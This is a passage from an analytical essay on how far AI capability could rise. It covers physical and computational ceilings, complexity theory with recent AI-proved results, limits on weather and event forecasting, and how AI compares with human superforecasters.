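| 5 | 96 | 2 | 48 |
| 6 | 384 | 2 | 192 |

The pace doubles in the fourth year, even though returns diminish as steeply as before, because the laboratory does much more research. It had to double its work each year to make one step a year, and it has to quadruple its work each year to make two. If its work grew more slowly, progress would slow too.

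If the laboratory gets the extra work done by buying more chips and hiring more people, it can keep up the faster pace only until its money runs out. If better AI does the extra work instead, the laboratory may be able to keep going with the chips it already has. In this example, each step would have to at least double the amount of research that AI could do on those chips. If each step raised that amount by only half, the difficulty would grow faster than the workforce, and progress would slow down.

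METR's assessment can't show which of these Anthropic is closer to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute could still have been growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without any growth in compute. A more direct test would give one research team a fixed number of chips and staff, let it use each new generation of AI, and measure whether its progress on a fixed set of problems sped up or slowed down.

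## Ceilings set by physics and mathematics

An AI that kept improving itself would eventually reach limits that no research can remove. Physics limits how much computing an agent can do with the energy it has, which affects how far its intelligence can rise. Mathematics limits what an agent can achieve with a given amount of computing, because some problems take an enormous number of steps even with the best possible method. People disagree about how far above the human level these limits are.

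### Energy per operation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer can use to erase a bit, a single 0 or 1. A memory cell may hold either value before erasure but holds a fixed one afterwards, so it becomes less disordered. Under the laws of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so erasing the bit must release enough heat to add at least as much disorder to the surroundings. At room temperature, this takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. One joule, roughly enough to lift an apple by a metre, can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

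*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by the research organisation Forethought (2025), uses this to estimate a rough limit for AI chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought assumes 10, to allow for intermediate steps. At that rate, an ordinary chip could do at most about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10<sup>13</sup>.

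For comparison, the brain does about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. This assumes that it runs on 20 watts and uses Forethought's assumption that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which we spread over 30 years. The result is very rough, since estimates of how much the brain computes differ by several factors of ten.

| | Operations per joule | Possible improvement before the limit |
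|---|---|---|
| AI chips in early 2025 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 million times |
| Human brain | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 600,000 times |
| Best chips of the current kind | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 15,000 times |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | none |

So the brain may still be a little more efficient than AI chips, but both are far from the limit. This limit may not be final, because it applies only to computations that erase information. If engineers could build a practical computer that could run every step backwards, it would not have to erase anything and could use less energy than the limit.

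### The speed of light

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. The fastest signals in the brain take about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine as large as a small country could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

A faster mind has to be smaller if it is to spend no more of its time waiting for signals than a brain does. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, would have to fit within 45 metres. A message between two such machines on opposite sides of the Earth would take at least 67 milliseconds, long enough for each to do as much thinking as a person does in 11 minutes. An AI spread across the planet would therefore work more like a group of colleagues exchanging emails than like a single brain.

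This limit does little to keep machines near the human level, since a building 45 metres across can hold far more computing hardware than a skull can. But the limit makes it harder to combine all the world's chips into one very fast mind, rather than many separate ones.

### How much room is left

Forethought combines improvements in hardware and software into one measure, effective compute. If a new program does the same job with half the computation, the effective compute of the existing chips doubles. Effective compute can rise through better chips, more chips or better software.

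Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient. Reaching Landauer's limit would take an entirely different technology and would make chips about a million times more efficient than today's.

The available energy limits how many chips can run. When Forethought made its estimate, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computing, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire energy output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

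The estimate for software is more speculative. Forethought guessed that GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This is 100,000 times the number a person needs for a lifetime of learning. If one operation in a computer does about as much as one in a brain, software could improve at least 100,000-fold.

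People are not ideal learners either. They spend only a small part of their lives studying, much of what they study is poor, and their brains evolved through blind search under biological constraints. Forethought estimates that removing these handicaps would add another four to ten orders of magnitude. That brings the total to between nine and fifteen orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, twelve.

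| What improves | Increase in effective compute, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Software only | 12 |
| Software and chip design | 18 |
| Software, chip design and chip production on Earth | 23 |
| The same, with all the sun's energy | 32 |

The hardware figures are based on fairly secure physics, but the software figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. It also depends on the assumption that operations in computers and brains are equally useful, which nobody has shown. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note. The note leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, and Forethought accepts that progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits.

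Effective compute also measures what goes into an AI, not how intelligent the AI is. An increase of twelve factors of ten, or a trillionfold, is about 40 doublings. If each doubling added the same number of points to an AI's score, as it roughly does in chess, the score would rise by 40 times that number of points rather than multiply by a trillion. Physics therefore gives us little reason to expect a ceiling soon, but we can't tell from physics how much an AI would gain before reaching one.

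### Why a million times more computing may add only 20 guests

Suppose a host has to invite each guest for either Friday or Saturday. The guests have set rules, such as "Anna comes on Friday, or Ben comes on Saturday, or Chloe comes on Friday". Meeting any one of the three conditions satisfies a rule, and the host wants a plan that satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-SAT.

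The simplest method is to check every possible plan. With one guest there are two plans, and each additional guest doubles the number.

| Guests | Possible plans | Time at a billion plans a second | Time on a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 37,000 years | 14 days |
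| 90 | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

Each extra guest doubles the work, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more guests in the same time. At Forethought's limits for hardware, with the best possible chips and all the energy of the sun, computing power would grow by a factor of 10^20, and the host could add only 66 guests.

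A cleverer method can help more than a faster computer. With the best methods that always work, each extra guest multiplies the work by only about 1.3, so a million times more computing can handle about 50 more guests instead of 20. But the work still grows exponentially and soon exceeds what any computer can do.

### The argument from complexity

Some sceptics conclude that even a superintelligence would not be very powerful. If most important problems are like the host's, a mind with vastly more computing power could solve only slightly larger versions of them.

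Naam made an early version of this argument about AI design. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice as much work, but that would only let it design a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued more generally that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, and that people who work on them need not fear running out of work.

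The writer Gwern Branwen collects these arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and sets out the steps they have in common:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to very hard classes of problem.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
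5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these steps but considers each one doubtful or false. Naam overlooks that an AI could always copy itself, which would produce a mind 100% as intelligent. He also assumes that the AI has a fixed amount of computing power. If each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the one before, an AI that can obtain more chips may still keep improving. Myhrvold's examples undermine his case. He contrasts hard mathematical problems with chess and Go, in which machines already beat people, but general versions of those games are at least as hard as 3-SAT.

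### Ways around a hard problem

An agent often doesn't need the exact answer. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. In the worst case, the work required by every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of cities. But by 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one, a difference that hardly matters to a delivery company.

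The worst case may also be rare. Complexity theorists usually study how a method performs on the hardest possible input, but practical problems are often much easier. Gwern mentions a planning program that turned one problem into a version of the host's puzzle with almost 20 million yes-or-no choices and solved it in 14.5 seconds. The program could not have checked every plan, but it could exploit the problem's structure.

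An agent can sometimes reach its goal without solving the hard problem. Breaking the code may be infeasible for a spy who wants to read an encrypted message, but there are other ways to get at the contents. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency also intercepted computers in the post, stole keys and exploited faulty software. We can therefore infer little about how safe a message is from how hard its code is to break.

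Finally, Gwern replies that a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was about 2,882, and the best chess program in 2016 had a rating of about 3,358. Ignoring draws, that lead gives the program about a 94% chance of winning a single game and a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Similarly, an investor who does 1% better than others every year can end up far ahead, as can a shipping company that saves 1% or 2% of its costs when profit margins are only a few per cent.

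These replies defeat the claim that complexity must keep every agent close to the human level. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, goes too far in denying that complexity theory has anything practical to contribute on the subject. In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter points out that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. Sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory predicts. The commenter thinks complexity is an even better guide when applied to average cases and approximate answers.

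Gwern's replies are also weaker for some tasks. Approximation doesn't help a code-breaker, because a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt a message. A small advantage matters most against a rival. A chess program slightly better than its opponent wins nearly every match, but a program that searches for drugs slightly better than its predecessor may only find slightly better drugs.

### A limit that AI proved

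Until recently, this debate was mostly about limits that researchers believed in but had not proved. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some important limits and disproved others.

The clearest new limit concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common calculations in AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers slowly reduced it to about 2.37. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, but many researchers expected that methods could get arbitrarily close to 2.

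In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the proof and extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent can't be any lower. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes the long-standing conjecture that people could multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries.

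*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a report by the technology site iXBT, gives the exact bound. Any method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices using only the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. The textbook method uses a trillion, so at this size no exact method of this kind can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

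The proof works by contradiction and uses a different task, which is checking several separate lists for repeated entries. Computer scientists already knew a minimum size for circuits that do this. OpenAI's model showed that a faster way to multiply matrices would let someone compress many of these circuits into one smaller than the minimum. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the specific exponent, 2.25, than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

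A superintelligence would have to obey this limit on matrix multiplication, just as we do. But the limit applies only to methods that use arithmetic operations to multiply any two matrices exactly. An AI developer could still save time by rounding the numbers, using matrices that are mostly zeros, or designing an AI that multiplies fewer matrices.

In November, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each proved another limit, this one with a wider gap between an easy problem and a hard one. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products, more than six billion for a grid with 13 rows, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut that computes the determinant of a grid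 with *n* rows in roughly *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. The models proved that the permanent has no such arithmetic shortcut, and that the work eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

### Limits that turned out not to exist

Other limits had seemed nearly as certain. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers. After failing for decades to do much better, researchers hypothesized that nobody could. They had a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, which takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for *n* places.

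*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjectures that 3SUM can't be solved in truly subquadratic time and that all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) can't be solved in truly subcubic time, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Researchers already knew how to turn a fast method for one of these problems into a fast method for another, but had mostly treated these links as evidence that all the problems were hard. When Claude found a faster way to look for triangles in a certain kind of network, the same links led to faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

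Intelligence made a difference here. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, without success. Claude's method starts from an identity published in 1981, so finding the method required no experiments or new data.

The same month, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis implies that the work in the host's problem must grow by at least some fixed factor, such as 1.3 or 1.01, for each extra guest. With the new methods, the factor keeps shrinking towards 1 as the guest list grows. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted it publicly for years, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

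AI also beat a famous barrier in computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a piece of music, into its component frequencies. For more than sixty years, the standard method had taken about *n* × log *n* steps for *n* measurements. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced this to about *n* × √(log *n*) and proved that no method in the same class can do better. OpenAI also found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* × log *n* steps, which most researchers had thought impossible.

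### How small some of the gains are

The new method for 3SUM takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps, and the one for shortest routes takes about *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>. The next table shows how much faster each new method would be for a million items (or a matrix with a million rows) if each of its steps took as long as a step of the old one.

| Problem | Best earlier method | New method | Speed-up for a million items |
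|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | about *n*<sup>2</sup> | *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> | 1.01 times |
| Shortest routes | about *n*<sup>3</sup> | *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> | 1.007 times |
| Fourier transform | *n* × log *n* | *n* × √(log *n*) | 4.5 times |
| Matrix multiplication | *n*<sup>2.371</sup> | *n*<sup>2.25</sup> | 5.3 times |

Halving the work in 3SUM would require a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The larger gains may not appear in practice either, because each step of a new method can take far more computation. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original argument for matrices gives no size at which the new approach would beat existing ones.

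The gain is even more remote for the host's problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how many guests the host would need before Anthropic's method beat the best older ones. The original version needs about 2<sup>2,200,000,000,000</sup> guests, and Majdoddin's improvements reduce that to about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup>. The paper also calculates that no method of the same general type could beat the older ones with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> guests, so the new method doesn't help a host with 50 or 90.

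Most of the theory built on the exponential time hypothesis also survives in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older conjecture, from 1990, can replace the hypothesis. According to this conjecture, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem in about 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. Many of the earlier conclusions still follow, with very slightly smaller exponents.

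One of these conclusions limits Gwern's reply about approximation. If the older conjecture is true, no fast method can always tell a guest list that lets the host satisfy every rule from one that forces the host to break some fixed share of them. For some problems, then, guaranteeing a good approximate answer can be almost as hard as guaranteeing an exact one, though typical guest lists may still be easy.

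### Proved limits and believed limits

People who expect a lot from superintelligence can point out that experts had studied 3SUM and 3-SAT for decades without breaking these barriers, and AI broke them within a few weeks. People may fail to find a better method because none exists or because they aren't clever enough to find it. Sceptics can reply that the improvements were too small to matter in practice, and that greater intelligence also uncovered limits that nobody had been able to prove.

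Both are right about these cases, but the cases are also a reason for sceptics to be more careful about which limits they rely on. Expert opinion was wrong in both directions, since researchers thought 3SUM could not get any easier when it could, and many thought the exponent for matrices could approach 2 when it can't. An argument that a superintelligence can't do something is therefore much weaker if it relies on a conjecture than if it relies on a proof.

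A proof applies only to the methods it covers. Long before 2026, researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for any method that works only by checking the signs of certain simple sums of three numbers from the list. They had also proved that finding all the shortest routes takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for methods that only add distances and pick the smallest. Both proofs are still correct, but Claude's method takes fewer steps because it turns the problems into questions about triangles and counts the triangles with ordinary multiplication, which the proofs did not cover.

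The most important limit in the complexity argument is unproven. Nearly all experts think the host's problem has no method whose work grows as some fixed power of the number of guests, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, but this is still an open question, known as P versus NP. According to Root.cz, Aaronson wrote after the November results that for the first time he felt a proof might not be far off. A proof that the experts are right would show that no agent, however intelligent, could solve every version of the host's problem quickly. It would not rule out a clever agent solving most of the versions that hosts actually face.

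## How far can a smarter agent predict the world and outplay people?

The host's guest list contains all the information needed to solve the puzzle, so faster computers and better methods can help. But forecasters often don't know some of the facts that determine the future, such as the exact air temperature over every field, and they can't learn them by thinking harder.

### How chaos uses up information

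In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. One example is repeatedly multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by ten and dropping the whole-number part, so that 0.283914 becomes 0.83914, then 0.3914, and so on. Someone who knows only the first six decimal places of the starting number will know one digit after five steps and none after six. Anyone can apply this rule perfectly, so a superintelligence with the same six digits would do no better. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely allows one more step of prediction.

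Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If forecasters halve their measurement error, they gain two days before the error grows back to its old size.

| Improvement in measurements | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

These returns diminish steeply but have no ceiling, whereas the real atmosphere may impose one. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at smaller scales grow faster, because a gust changes much more quickly than a storm. Suppose the first improvement in measurement extends the forecast by four days, the next by two, the next by one, and so on. The total gain would then never pass eight days, however good the measurements became. Some researchers reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of limit.

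### "Superintelligence is not omniscience"

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos prevents any real agent from doing this. Instruments have limited precision, theories are approximate, and outside influences interfere. A more intelligent agent could reduce some of these errors, but quantum mechanics guarantees a little uncertainty at the atomic scale, and chaos can amplify it to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

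Physicists have reportedly measured the electron's magnetic moment to nine significant figures. If weather stations were that precise and errors doubled every two days, forecasts would still become useless after about two months.

Heninger and Johnson leave open that intelligence could be useful in a chaotic world. Statistics often stay predictable even when individual events do not. In the multiplication example, someone who knows only six digits of the starting number can't predict where the number will be after a hundred steps. But for almost every starting number, it will spend about a tenth of its time between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A superintelligence might find patterns like this that people have missed. But in some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

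The argument may also apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although they don't always. Nobody knows whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable, but Heninger and Johnson think it probably does in some important respects. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely for long. But an agent can influence people without precise control. A shopkeeper who discounts a coat can be fairly sure of selling more of them without being able to predict which customers will buy one.

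An agent can also steer things it can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a hand will be leaning in a minute, but a person can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can similarly hold a chaotic system in a regular motion. Sensitivity to small changes even helps someone who can make them. In the multiplication example, a person who could read and alter the seventh decimal place could choose the first digit six steps later by changing the number by less than a millionth.

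To steer a system, an agent has to keep measuring it and correct errors faster than they grow. This is easy when balancing a broom, but no one can come close to doing it with the atmosphere. So chaos is a much greater obstacle to an agent that makes a plan for next year and leaves than to one that keeps adjusting.

### Is two weeks really the limit for weather?

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. The estimate dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Researchers with better models have since changed the estimate only modestly.

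In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of past weather. They started with a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at one moment, ran GraphCast forward and compared its forecast with the actual weather. Then they calculated how to change the starting conditions to make the forecast fit better, and repeated the process many times.

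Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The alterations were no larger than the errors such reconstructions typically contain, but they reduced the error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases that they fitted over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that suitable starting conditions exist but leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. The average of their alterations, the part a forecaster might hope to reuse on other days, reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

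The alterations may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. The forecasts improved by about as much, so the improvement doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they improved both models' forecasts, which narrowed the gap between the models' improvements from 64% to 10%. Changes that pass this test are more likely to be real corrections to the weather data.

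AI weather models also fail to show the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast changes in the air. They trained networks on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables reproduced the butterfly effect. Those trained only on the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not reproduce it, but they forecast those variables about seven times more accurately. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps did so for only 2 days.

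GraphCast may therefore be a poor test of whether the butterfly effect limits forecasts. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model, so perhaps small errors barely affect large weather patterns. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a forecast fitted to 32 days of real weather is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds without such fitting. AI models also have trouble with long forecasts for other reasons. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year, and some became unstable, drifted or stopped following the seasonal cycle.

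AI weather forecasting also shows how a limit on one method can be mistaken for a limit on the task, as happened with 3SUM. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn patterns that apply to many different days, and after training on about 40 years of records, AI models now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures.

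### What intelligence can remove from a forecast

Nobody can calculate a limit on how accurately elections or wars can be predicted, as meteorologists try to do for weather. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people already forecast such events almost as accurately as possible, and that AI will therefore not do meaningfully better.

In the earlier example of a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster had an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). More generally, if the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

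*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A more intelligent forecaster can shrink the second term by bringing *q* closer to *p*. Only better data can reduce the first term, which is called the irreducible error.

In practice, we see only the total score, not the two terms separately, but the irreducible part can't be larger than the total. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored about 0.039 on one set of questions about world events. A perfect forecaster would average about that score on events with a 96% chance of happening. The organisers adjust scores for difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but these questions must on average have been much more predictable than a close election.

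### AI against the best human forecasters

Those questions came from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of each forecaster's score depends on data series such as interest rates and share prices, and half on questions from prediction sites, where people forecast or bet on events. The institute's early comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Its later comparison, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

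AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction sites. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and without the teams in which they do best.

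On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting tournament had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

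*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Period | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
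| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten beat every individual AI system.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched the best people but has not clearly surpassed them. But we would also expect these results if AI were on its way past the human level. To tell which is happening, researchers will have to see whether AI stays level with the best people for several years or pulls ahead.

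Even a long tie between AI and human forecasters might not show that both have reached the limit, because the AI systems may be borrowing human judgement. When the organisers of ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current prices on prediction sites, its forecasts almost matched them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. On questions where they were given these prices, most did worse than the prices, and none reliably did better after correction for the number of tests. An AI that mostly copies prices will level off wherever the people who set them do, even if much better forecasts are possible.

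Some AI developers appear to beat prediction market prices. Hindustan Times reports that one turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet had been fair and the developer had no skill, the chance of this would have been at most about 1 in 55,000. However, a large market has so many traders that a few could be this lucky, and the press doesn't cover the ones who lose small sums.

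Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. The simple models may already have been close to the best possible, but these percentages are hard to interpret. They refer to root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which falls only slightly when forecasts of uncertain events improve. In one of the essay's examples, a forecaster who changed an election forecast from 60% to the true probability would reduce this error by only 2.3%. A 3% gain could therefore be a small part of the possible improvement or nearly all of it. The essay gives about a 70% chance that much better forecasting is possible.

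### Forecasts that would matter more to an agent

An agent that wants to change the world needs to predict what its actions would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that such predictions are harder to test than ordinary forecasts. If forecasters expect a weak economy after a certain party wins an election, the party's policies might be the cause, or a weak economy might have helped it win. About a year before the essay, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are now testing these systems on the strategy game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

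AI's ability to forecast years ahead is also largely untested, since researchers would have to wait years for the answers. Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated what AI would achieve. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

### Why limits don't place people near them

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that we can't infer from this how close people are to them. His best example is the tournament in which researchers first identified superforecasters. These volunteers made more accurate forecasts than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, so the analysts' performance was not the limit. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away.

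But Sotala also describes an earlier study in which experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They asked how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

The experts may also have failed for lack of feedback, since people improve at a task only when they find out how they did. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never learn. AI developers can have a system practice on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, asking for a forecast and then telling it what happened, and they can repeat this as often as they like. An AI could therefore get practice that no human analyst has had, although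 this would help only if the past contains patterns that still apply.

AI can also use more data to reduce error that would be irreducible with less. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company writes that the company's system can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, it read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. The forecaster thinks AI systems are still well below their ceiling, partly because many can't open some ordinary web pages.

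### When being slightly better is enough

In a contest, an agent only has to do better than its opponent. Sotala cites Kahneman and Klein's examples of poker and warfare, where luck matters greatly but better decisions reliably improve the chances of winning.

The value of a small advantage depends on the form of the contest. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each round. If winning the most rounds decides the contest, that side wins about 84% of contests with 101 rounds and 99.9% of contests with 1,001. But if a single loss is fatal, the same side has about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving ten rounds. A slightly more intelligent agent would therefore do well in a long series of small trades and badly in a series of all-or-nothing gambles.

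Chess games in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces show how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, giving him a different small advantage each time, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won 2½–1½. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against David Smerdon, a grandmaster well below Nakamura's level, and lost 5–1.

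A missing knight matters more as pieces are traded. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, each side starts with 39 points. Without a knight, the chess engine Komodo starts with 36, only 8% fewer. If each side then loses its queen, both rooks and three bishops or knights in trades, Komodo has 8 points to its opponent's 11, or 27% fewer. A careful opponent can therefore trade pieces to reach a simple position, where Komodo has few chances to use its greater skill.

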